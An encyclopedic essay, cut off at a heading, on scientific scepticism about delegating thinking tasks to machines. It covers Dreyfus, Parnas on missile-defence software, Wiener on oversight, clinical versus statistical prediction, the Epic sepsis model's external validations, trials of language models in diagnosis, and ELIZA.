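# Scientific scepticism about delegating cognitive tasks to machines

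## What is handed over, and what the sceptics doubt

Scientific scepticism about delegating cognitive tasks to machines is a body of argument and evidence about when people should rely on a machine for work they otherwise do by thinking. It took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, when programs that played draughts and proved textbook theorems led some researchers to predict that machines would soon match the whole range of human thought. The critics came from mathematics, philosophy, psychology and software engineering, and some had built such systems themselves.

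A cognitive task is one that people do by judging, inferring, remembering, writing or deciding. Delegating it means letting a machine produce the judgement or result, whether or not a person reviews it.

A clerk who decides whether a company should pay its employees' travel claims reads the receipts, compares them with the rules and sometimes notices something odd, such as a restaurant bill from a Sunday when nobody was travelling. In the lightest form of delegation, a program marks each claim "pay" or "query", and the clerk still decides every one. With more delegation, the program decides, and the clerk reviews its decisions on Friday before the company pays. In the fullest form, the program pays or refuses claims overnight, and nobody checks unless an employee complains. In practice these arrangements overlap. A clerk who has agreed with the program four hundred times in a row, and now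 clicks "accept" without opening the receipt, has in effect left the decision to the program.

The program might consist of rules that somebody wrote. By 2026 it may well be a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, like those behind present chatbots. Or it may be an AI agent, which uses a language model and software tools to work towards a goal in many steps. An agent could read the claim, look up the train fare, write to the employee and make the payment.

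### The doubt that machines can do the task

Some sceptics object that the program cannot tell a proper claim from an improper one. Others accept that it usually can, but think the company should still not let it decide. The first objection dominated the early debate.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared these forecasts with the results. A geometry program had proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, using a proof that Pappus had announced around 300 AD. An admirer of the program had claimed that the greatest mathematicians had missed this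 proof for two thousand years. The chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

Dreyfus also argued that the trouble would last. Suppose a program has to pick the winner of a horse race. A programmer can enter each horse's age, jockey and past results. But one horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or a jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and either fact might decide the race. Nobody can list all such facts in advance. A program that examined every one would never finish, and one that kept to a fixed list would sometimes miss a fact that an intelligent person would catch. Dreyfus held that people escape this dilemma because they keep an open-ended background of facts at the edge of attention, which he called fringe consciousness.

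Dreyfus credited people with two further abilities that rules could not replace. The first is telling the essential from the incidental in a problem that nobody has yet defined. A program that plans its own work needs this ability too, and if a higher planning program has to supply it, that program needs it in turn, and so on without end. The second is tolerating ambiguity, which lets people make a word only as precise as the occasion demands. A program that must fix the meaning of each word from its context has to interpret the context first, but the context consists of other words that need interpreting too. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus added that much of human skill is tacit know-how, which people can't state and so can't write down for a machine.

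From this he predicted that programs would be able to handle simple formal systems such as logic and draughts, but chess only to a small extent. He considered everyday language, riddles, translation in context and the recognition of distorted patterns "totally intractable" for digital computers, and his table of activities listed "None" under the kind of program that could handle them.

Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Dreyfus's claims fared no better in the long run. After losing a game to an MIT program in 1967, he protested, correctly, that he had never said a computer could not play chess. He had written, though, that there would always be games people could win and machines could not, while granting that in a finite game such as chess this was only a practical obstacle, which machines have since overcome. He was more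 seriously wrong about language. Systems running on digital computers now translate in context, answer riddles, read distorted handwriting and make reasonable sense of vague requests. They make mistakes, some of them strange, but Dreyfus's entry of "None" for such tasks is no longer defensible.

In 1968 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, identified a weak step in the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument. His reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (available at the Daily Papert), charged Dreyfus with treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Part of Dreyfus's critique still holds up well. Nobody got a machine to handle ordinary language by writing out the background of human life as rules, and the systems that succeeded learned from examples. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, contrasted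 these two traditions, one built on logic and problem solving, the other on statistics and learning. In 1965 Dreyfus had already quoted with approval Claude Shannon's idea of a computer whose single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions. That is a fair description of a neural network, but Dreyfus was wrong to think that such a machine could not be a digital computer.

Shannon's phrase also suggests a drawback. If no component does anything easy to describe, nobody can work out why the machine gave its answer by inspecting the components. Sceptics still doubt what machines can do, but their doubts are now about particular tasks, and people can usually test them by trying the machine on the task. Doubts about whether to trust the machines have grown as the machines have improved.

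### Reliability, and software that nobody can test

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, held that people should not hand over some tasks, however well a machine performs them. Most sceptics raise more modest doubts, starting with whether the machine will be right when it matters. Reliability here means how often a system is right under the conditions in which people use it. A system's score on the cases used to build it is poor evidence of reliability. External validation, which tests the system on people or places that played no part in building it, provides better evidence.

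The rarer a failure has to be, the more testing is needed. If a system handles *n* cases without failing, and those cases are a fair sample of the ones it will handle in use, then its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. (The figure comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*.) For example, if a program processes 3,000 expense claims without failing, its failure rate is below about one in a thousand, with the same confidence. This result does not cover kinds of claim that were missing from the sample.

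In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, David Parnas (1985) examined a case in which *n* was zero. President Reagan had called in 1983 for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Its computers would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct the weapons, with little possibility of human intervention. Parnas served on the panel advising on this software until he resigned in June 1985. He was not opposed to military work. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop the battle computer program of the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber and still consulted for the Navy.

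His argument starts from the difference between continuous and discrete systems. In a continuous system such as an amplifier, a small change in the input makes a small change in the output, so a test at one point is evidence about the points nearby. A program is a discrete system with an enormous number of separate states, and one altered digit can send it down a branch that nobody has ever run. Computer circuits also have many states, but unlike most software, they repeat the same small units, which engineers can test exhaustively.

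Parnas argued that large programs become dependable mostly through use. Programmers write a program, test it, release it once new errors turn up slowly enough for managers to accept, and repair it in the field. He recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Missile defence software could not become dependable this way, because nobody can stage a realistic attack beforehand, the enemy can change its decoys on the day, and the battle leaves no time for repairs. Parnas also saw problems with the proposed substitutes. A mathematical proof of correctness needs a specification, and nobody knew enough about the attack to write one they could trust. Expert systems copy the rules of human experts, and he doubted that anyone was expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

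Parnas's conclusion was about confidence in the software, and some of the replies did not address it. A *Statement on SDI* (1985), preserved in the files of the AI researcher John McCarthy, objected that no principle of computer science limits how many correct lines people can write, and cited AT&T's telephone-switching program of nearly 50 million lines. But a telephone exchange carries live calls every day, and a missile defence would have no comparable experience of real use.

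The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, gave a better answer in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It conceded that software of this size would contain errors and that only war could test the whole system. It pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles, yet planners had confidence in them. Because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's, planners can use individual test results, such as 16 hits in 20, to estimate how a full attack would go. The panel likewise proposed building the defence from parts that depend little on one another, and found that in certain cases tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. This design would let engineers test the parts, run many simulated battles and feed simulated attacks through the deployed system.

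The argument depends on whether failures are independent. If each of a thousand missiles has its own 80 per cent chance of working, about 800 will work, and the number will seldom be off by more than 25. If they all share a single flaw that shows itself in one war out of five, the average is still 800, but in any given war either all of them work or none do. Copies of one program share their flaws in this way. Loose coordination stops a fault in one station from spreading to the next, but every station can still make the same mistake about an unfamiliar decoy. The panel wanted several simulators and independent validation of them, which guards against careless modelling better than against an enemy's surprise.

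In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of Congress, found a significant probability that the software would cause a catastrophic failure. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* reports this finding and rejects it. The dispute was never tested, because the United States did not build the system as Reagan had described it. Parnas's argument does not extend to all delegation. An expenses program makes small, frequent and reversible errors, and the company can learn from them. His argument is strongest for systems that must work the first time they are put to real use.

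### Opacity

A company can know that its program is right 98% of the time and still be unable to tell an employee why the program refused her claim. A system is opaque when the people affected by a result, or those checking it, cannot find out how the system reached it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced this opacity to secrecy, lack of expertise, and scale and complexity.

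A firm or government may deliberately keep a system's workings secret, to protect its trade or to stop people from gaming the rules. An auditor with legal powers can end that secrecy. Even when the workings are disclosed, most people cannot read code, though education or a hired specialist can help. Scale and complexity prevent even specialists from understanding a system. A learning system may combine a vast number of numerical weights, and it need not divide up a problem as a person would. Publishing the code, a common demand, may therefore not help the employee with the refused claim understand the decision.

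An obvious retort, which draws on Dreyfus, is that if human skill is largely tacit, the clerk cannot fully explain herself either. That seems right, and it means that a complete account of a machine's inner workings is too much to ask. But the employee can question the clerk, point to a receipt she overlooked and appeal to her manager. A useful explanation from a machine would have to let people do the same things. One can test this by giving people the explanation and checking whether they predict the system's answers on new cases, or catch its errors, more often than people who never saw it.

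Two tools could help people check a machine's work. A chain of thought is the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. People or programs can read it, but it may not report what really produced the answer. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, is a program that mechanically checks a proof written in a formal language. Because it checks the proof itself, how the machine found the proof is almost irrelevant. Few tasks outside mathematics can be checked this way, and no program can prove, for example, that a claim for a taxi fare was honest.

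### Speed and supervision

Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human criticism of a machine may come too late to matter. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He allowed that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But correcting a machine requires understanding it, and because machines act faster than people do, that understanding may come only after the machine has finished.

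An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he no longer senses their position. His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The damage occurs because the factory acts faster than its owner learns of the results, even though no rapid calculation is involved.

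Wiener's best evidence was a draughts program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Dreyfus mocked him for also thinking well of the chess programs of the day, but Wiener's argument depends on actions taking effect before anyone can review them, not on those programs. The company can hold every payment until Friday, though it then loses some of the speed for which it bought the program. Holding actions for review does not work where waiting would defeat the purpose, as in missile defence. An AI agent that takes hundreds of steps while its supervisor reads the first few falls between these two cases.

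Human oversight refers to arrangements by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an automated system. Wiener's argument implies that supervisors need information and time as well as authority. They must also stay attentive. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its lack of a query, despite other available evidence. For example, the clerk sees the Sunday restaurant bill but pays it because the program has not queried it. The opposite error is to trust a system too little, as when a clerk wastes time redoing every decision of an excellent program. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its actual performance warrants, which is possible only with evidence of its reliability.

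### Dependence

Supervision also takes skill, and delegation may weaken that skill. Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task demands. Most of it is harmless, such as writing a shopping list. Sceptics worry about what happens when the aid fails, or when someone has to judge whether it has failed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the loss of skill as a central problem of industrial automation, and researchers have since begun to measure it.

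Delegating a task to a machine can cause people to lose a skill or prevent them from learning it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had: after three years with the program, the clerk no longer notices the odd receipt. Her successor, who started after the program arrived, never learned to notice it, and so has lost nothing. Tests that compare people with their own earlier performance will detect the clerk's decline but not her successor's failure to learn. To detect that failure, researchers have to compare trainees who learned with and without the aid, testing both groups unaided.

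The arrangements that preserved a skill within an institution can also disappear. The company stops training clerks, the senior colleague who knew the awkward cases retires, and nobody updates the manual. Experiments on individuals will not detect this loss, and it is harder to reverse than one person's loss of practice because no one is left to teach the skill.

How much this matters depends on the machine. If the program were always available and always right, the company could let its staff lose the skill, as most offices have with long division. The less reliable or more opaque the program is, the more the company needs somebody who can do the claims by hand. It could check whether it still has such a person by switching the program off for a week.

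## Clinical prediction by formula and by doctor

Psychologists began comparing expert judgement with fixed rules before there were computers to apply the rules. In most comparisons, the experts were less accurate than the rules or only as accurate. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, collected these studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical prediction" to mean that somebody considers the facts about a person and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, an equation, a table or a simple count turns the facts into a forecast, and everyone who applies it correctly gets the same answer. A clerk with a scoring sheet can do this, so the "machine" need not be a computer.

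Meehl found about 20 studies. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. (Meehl had credited one study to the clinicians, but a later statistical correction made it a tie.)

In the oldest study, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, were favourable for each of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They predicted success on parole slightly better than the count did and failure much worse, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only a student's aptitude score and school grades. The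 counsellors also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. They predicted as well as the equation for women and less well for men.

The widest gap came from a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. A 30-item scale put about 81 per cent of 343 patients in the right outcome category, compared with about 45 per cent for the psychiatric staff. But many of the items were psychiatric judgements, including whether a patient's character was "oral-erotic" or "anal-erotic". Psychiatrists still made the observations and would have delegated only the step of combining them into a forecast. Most of the evidence in this tradition concerns that step.

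*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove and four colleagues, analysed every comparison of clinicians and formulas they could find on health and human behaviour, 136 studies in all. Grove and Meehl counted one method as more accurate only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By this standard the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and 64 were ties. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Clinicians often had more information than the formula and never had less, and their experience made little difference. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common.

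Grove and Meehl were inclined to credit the 64 ties to the formula because it is cheaper, but lower cost does not make it more accurate. They also left out some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict, so their analysis provides little evidence about doctors who settle the easy cases and order more tests for the rest. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to how much evidence each requires before diagnosing disease. A doctor who sends patients home only when she is nearly certain they are well will miss fewer diseases and raise more false alarms than a rule that requires stronger evidence of disease, even if both assess the evidence equally well.

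### Why simple formulas do well

Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formulas do not even need the weights that best fit past outcomes. A proper linear model uses those weights, multiplying each fact by its weight and adding up the results. An improper one gets its weights some other way, for instance by making them all equal.

One of Dawes's examples was graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with teachers' ratings of the same students some years later, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A proper model using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on students not used to fit it. Equal weights reached 0.48. Random weights averaged 0.39, provided that each counted in the right direction.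 The comparison is slightly unfair to the committee, because Dawes could follow only the students it had admitted and a narrow range of ratings lowers the correlation, but the committee still did much worse than a simple sum of the three measures.

Equal weights work because useful predictors tend to be correlated. If test scores and grades are on the same scale and correlate at 0.5, a total that counts them equally correlates at 0.98 with one that counts test scores double, so the two totals rank applicants almost identically. Slightly wrong weights therefore reduce accuracy only a little, and weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

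People lose accuracy because they apply their own policy unevenly. A psychologist's ratings can be modelled as a steady policy plus day-to-day variation unrelated to the patient's condition. If that variation makes up a fraction *v* of the variance in the ratings, their correlation with the truth is √(1 − *v*) times what the policy alone would achieve. Dawes reported that psychologists who used a personality test to tell neurotic from psychotic patients averaged a correlation of 0.28. Linear formulas that imitated the same psychologists, and used no information the psychologists lacked, averaged 0.31. If a fifth of the variance in the psychologists' ratings was day-to-day variation, that alone would explain the gap.

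Meehl allowed one clear exception. If a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, a forecaster who learns that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Dreyfus's racehorse with an allergy is the same kind of case. Dreyfus concluded that such facts would make programs fail, but Meehl looked at how often they spoiled a forecast. They seldom did, because facts this decisive are rare.

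In practice, experts find too many exceptions to a formula. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, describes a formula for detecting progressive brain impairment that classified 83 per cent of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians managed 58 per cent unaided and 75 per cent when they also saw the formula's answer, so they would have done better by copying it. A rule for overriding a formula should therefore allow few exceptions, and whoever overrides it should record how the overrides turn out.

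### Losing faith after one mistake

People also tend to abandon a formula after seeing it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper of that title. They paid participants to forecast how well business students would do, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Some had first seen a series of the model's forecasts and learned the true answers. People's forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's for the students, and nearly twice the model's error for the states. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it do better than they did.

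A single failure is weak evidence for scepticism. If a system errs in 5 per cent of cases and doctors err in 10 per cent, the system will still make 50 errors per thousand patients that a sceptic could cite. The sceptic has to compare error rates and the harm each kind of error does. One failure can still matter a great deal if it exposes a fault that will recur, such as a program reading a missing laboratory result as zero. The fault is then the reason to stop using the program, and investigators can check other records for it.

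### The Epic sepsis model

The good record of formulas comes from comparisons where researchers checked forecasts against outcomes. Hospitals have sometimes adopted a formula without that check. Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals and health systems. The model scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives.

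Epic developed and validated its sepsis prediction model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 when the model was tested on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

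Much of the gap arose because the two sides defined sepsis prediction differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could be credited with predicting cases that a doctor had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a doctor had intervened. Hospitals buy an alert to find cases their doctors have missed, and Epic's figure did not measure how well the model did that, although Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating it.

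The published counts cover 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) of 33 per cent. It flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. Flagging the same number at random would have caught 18 per cent of the cases. Staff would have had to assess about 8.3 flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Sepsis was present in 12 per cent of flagged stays, compared with just under 7 per cent of all stays.

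Weak discrimination explains part of this, but even a good model raises mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Imagine a far better one that catches 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags only 10 per cent of the other patients:

| Patients with the condition | True alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
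| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 7% | 63 | 93 | 40% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The model is equally good in every row. False alarms come from the healthy patients, and when there are 99 of them for every sick one, even a small error rate among them can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If *p* is the share of patients who are ill, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, the share of alarms that are true is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). A nurse who knows only that the model is "90 per cent accurate" therefore knows very little about whether the alert on her screen is true. Nurses who learn that most alerts are false may also start to ignore the true ones.

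Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that the researchers had set the threshold too low for ordinary ward staff. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the two-thirds of cases that the model was already missing, and the AUC, which covers all thresholds, would have stayed at 0.63. The company's better point was that the model picked out 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That matters for a disease this dangerous, but the hospital would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each of them, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the staff would otherwise have been doing.

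The model's performance also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 from outside tests of the original version. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Piatek reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when the COVID-19 pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that only 7.6 per cent of alerts in two county emergency departments were followed by sepsis within six hours. None of these findings required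 access to the model's inner workings, since outsiders can test even a secret formula if they have its scores and the patients' records.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before, and each hospital system trains it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were consistent with the outside test. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the new version had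 sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version.

These results are an improvement and show that criticism can lead to a better product, but they need some discounting. The score at which the model caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many cases or raise many false alarms. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic does not consider the scores reliable at that stage. At Michigan these were 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would cut the model's sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 per cent. Patients also counted as sepsis cases only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help to get the patient counted as a case and the alert counted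 as correct.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided this last problem by running the new version without showing staff its scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, reported AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three official definitions of sepsis. At one threshold the model caught 82 per cent of cases, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients for each true case. The workload per case was about the same as in the 2021 study, but the model caught a far larger share of cases.

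Some of the high AUCs come from including patients who are easy to classify. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only scores produced before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common first step when sepsis is suspected.

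Neither of these 2026 studies measured whether patients did better. Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of the old version's alerts, which Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022. It took place in a Cleveland emergency department, where the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients whose alerts were visible to staff got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more of the next month alive and out of hospital. The trial was small, with about 600 patients at one site, but it suggests that a mediocre predictor can help when someone has the job of acting on it. Even an excellent predictor may have no effect if staff ignore it. By August 2025 the new version was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

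### Language models in diagnosis

A doctor can ask a language model about any patient in ordinary words. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through written cases, some with the language model GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference sources. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, that the doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Similarly, in the brain-impairment study of the 1980s, clinicians who saw the formula's answer still did worse than the formula. The doctors in the 2024 trial may have kept their own diagnosis when GPT-4 disagreed, or asked it questions too narrow to get its best answers.

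Later trials suggest that the result depends on how doctors use the model. In a 2025 trial by Goh's group, 92 doctors answered questions about treatment and further care, where there is often no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues tested a system that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 82 to 85 per cent with it and 75 per cent without it, while the system alone scored about 90 per cent. In Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave doctors 20 hours of training in using language models before a trial. Those then given GPT-4o scored 71 per cent, against 43 per cent for those without it. Gains this large and consistent contradict the general claim that language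 models do not help doctors to diagnose.

The same group in Pakistan then tested the effect of wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), they gave 44 doctors trained in using AI advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent, while the others scored 85 per cent. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss averaged more than 20 points per case. The doctors could ignore the advice and had recently learned about its weaknesses, so a warning that models make mistakes is evidently not enough protection.

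Every participant in the trial received advice, so it cannot show whether bad advice left the doctors worse off than no advice, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use such a system. Suppose correct advice adds 10 points to a doctor's score and wrong advice subtracts 20. The system then helps on average as long as fewer than a third of its answers are wrong. Current models are wrong far less often than that on many written cases. But the average is a poor guide if the errors cluster in cases where a mistake kills the patient, or if they are worded so fluently that nobody thinks to check them.

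Written cases also leave out much of the work, because somebody has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and put them in order. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues had about 1,300 members of the British public use language models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, which was no better than people without them. The users left out symptoms, or failed to pick the right suggestion from the several they received. Doctors will describe a case better than this, but they also leave things out when they are tired and the patient is confused.

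False alarms are a problem here too. Most test cases describe someone who is ill, often with a rare disease. A model that diagnoses such cases well may suggest rare diseases just as readily for the hundreds of patients who have a cold, and a test made up only of such cases won't reveal this. Each needless scan or biopsy that follows carries a risk. To measure the rate of false alarms, researchers have to test the model on all patients who seek care.

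Breast screening offers stronger evidence. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. Sánchez recounts that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 for the usual method, with 44 per cent less reading work. Before the next screening, 1.55 cancers per thousand women came to light in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the lighter workload had not led to more missed cancers. The researchers have not reported the effect on deaths or on the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy have also found higher detection rates.

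One of the larger tests of a language model in everyday care took place at 15 primary-care clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), covered 39,849 patient visits and compared clinicians who had a model that reviewed their notes and warned of likely mistakes with clinicians who did not. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the model. At follow-up, 3.8 per cent of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

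## Psychotherapy by program

In the Nairobi clinics, a clinician mediated between the language model and the patient. A psychotherapy program talks to the patient directly, and the conversation is the treatment. Psychiatrists proposed such programs in 1966, and the computer scientist whose work made the idea famous spent much of his later life arguing against it.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

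Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that used a script to turn whatever a user typed into a reply. The script was a list of keywords with rules attached to each. A decomposition rule is a pattern that splits a sentence into numbered parts. A reassembly rule builds the reply from stock words and one or more of those parts. The best-known script imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who mostly reflects patients' words back to them.

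In the published example, the user at one point types "It's true. I am unhappy". ELIZA reads from left to right, finds no keyword before the full stop and discards "It's true". In the rest it swaps "I" for "you" and "am" for "are", which leaves "you are unhappy". The word "I" is a keyword, so ELIZA tries the decomposition rules attached to it. The first looks for "you want" or "you need" and fails. The second looks for "you are", followed somewhere by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". This pattern fits, and "unhappy" becomes part 5. (Parts 1 and 4 hold any words before "you" and after "are", and here they are empty.)

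The first reassembly rule for this pattern is "I am sorry to hear you are", followed by part 5. ELIZA had used it a moment earlier, when the user typed that her boyfriend said she was depressed. Because ELIZA goes through the whole list of rules before repeating one, it now takes the second and prints "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy".

When a sentence contains several keywords, ELIZA responds to the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranks "I", because Weizenbaum thought that people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind. When there is no keyword, ELIZA prints something like "Please go on" or goes back to an earlier remark. At the end of the example, the user, who has been talking about her father, types the single word "Bullies". That word is not on the keyword list, so ELIZA rewords an earlier sentence, which it had stored because it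 contained "my". The resulting question, whether this has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here, reads like a therapist's insight.

Weizenbaum had his program imitate a therapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Because patients read meaning into the replies themselves, the program could work with a dictionary of about 50 keywords.

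### What users made of it

According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret what they read in conversation, and had not set out to invent a chatbot. Users misinterpreted ELIZA more than he expected, and some were hard to convince that it was not human. His secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* takes its title from such reactions. Weizenbaum concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Others later coined the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding because of what it prints.

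Weizenbaum's anecdotes do not show that users were deluded. People also want privacy when they write a diary, without thinking that the diary understands them. The secretary may not have wanted her employer to read over her shoulder. Weizenbaum did not count how many users held each belief about ELIZA, or compare the program with anything else. The anecdotes do support the weaker claim that people will confide in a program while knowing that it is a program.

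The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, with Watt and Gilbert, described a similar program in *A computer method of psychotherapy* (1966) and suggested that hospitals short of therapists could use it once it was ready. They wrote that one shared computer might treat several hundred patients an hour, and that therapists would keep their jobs and help to design and run the system.

### Weizenbaum's objection

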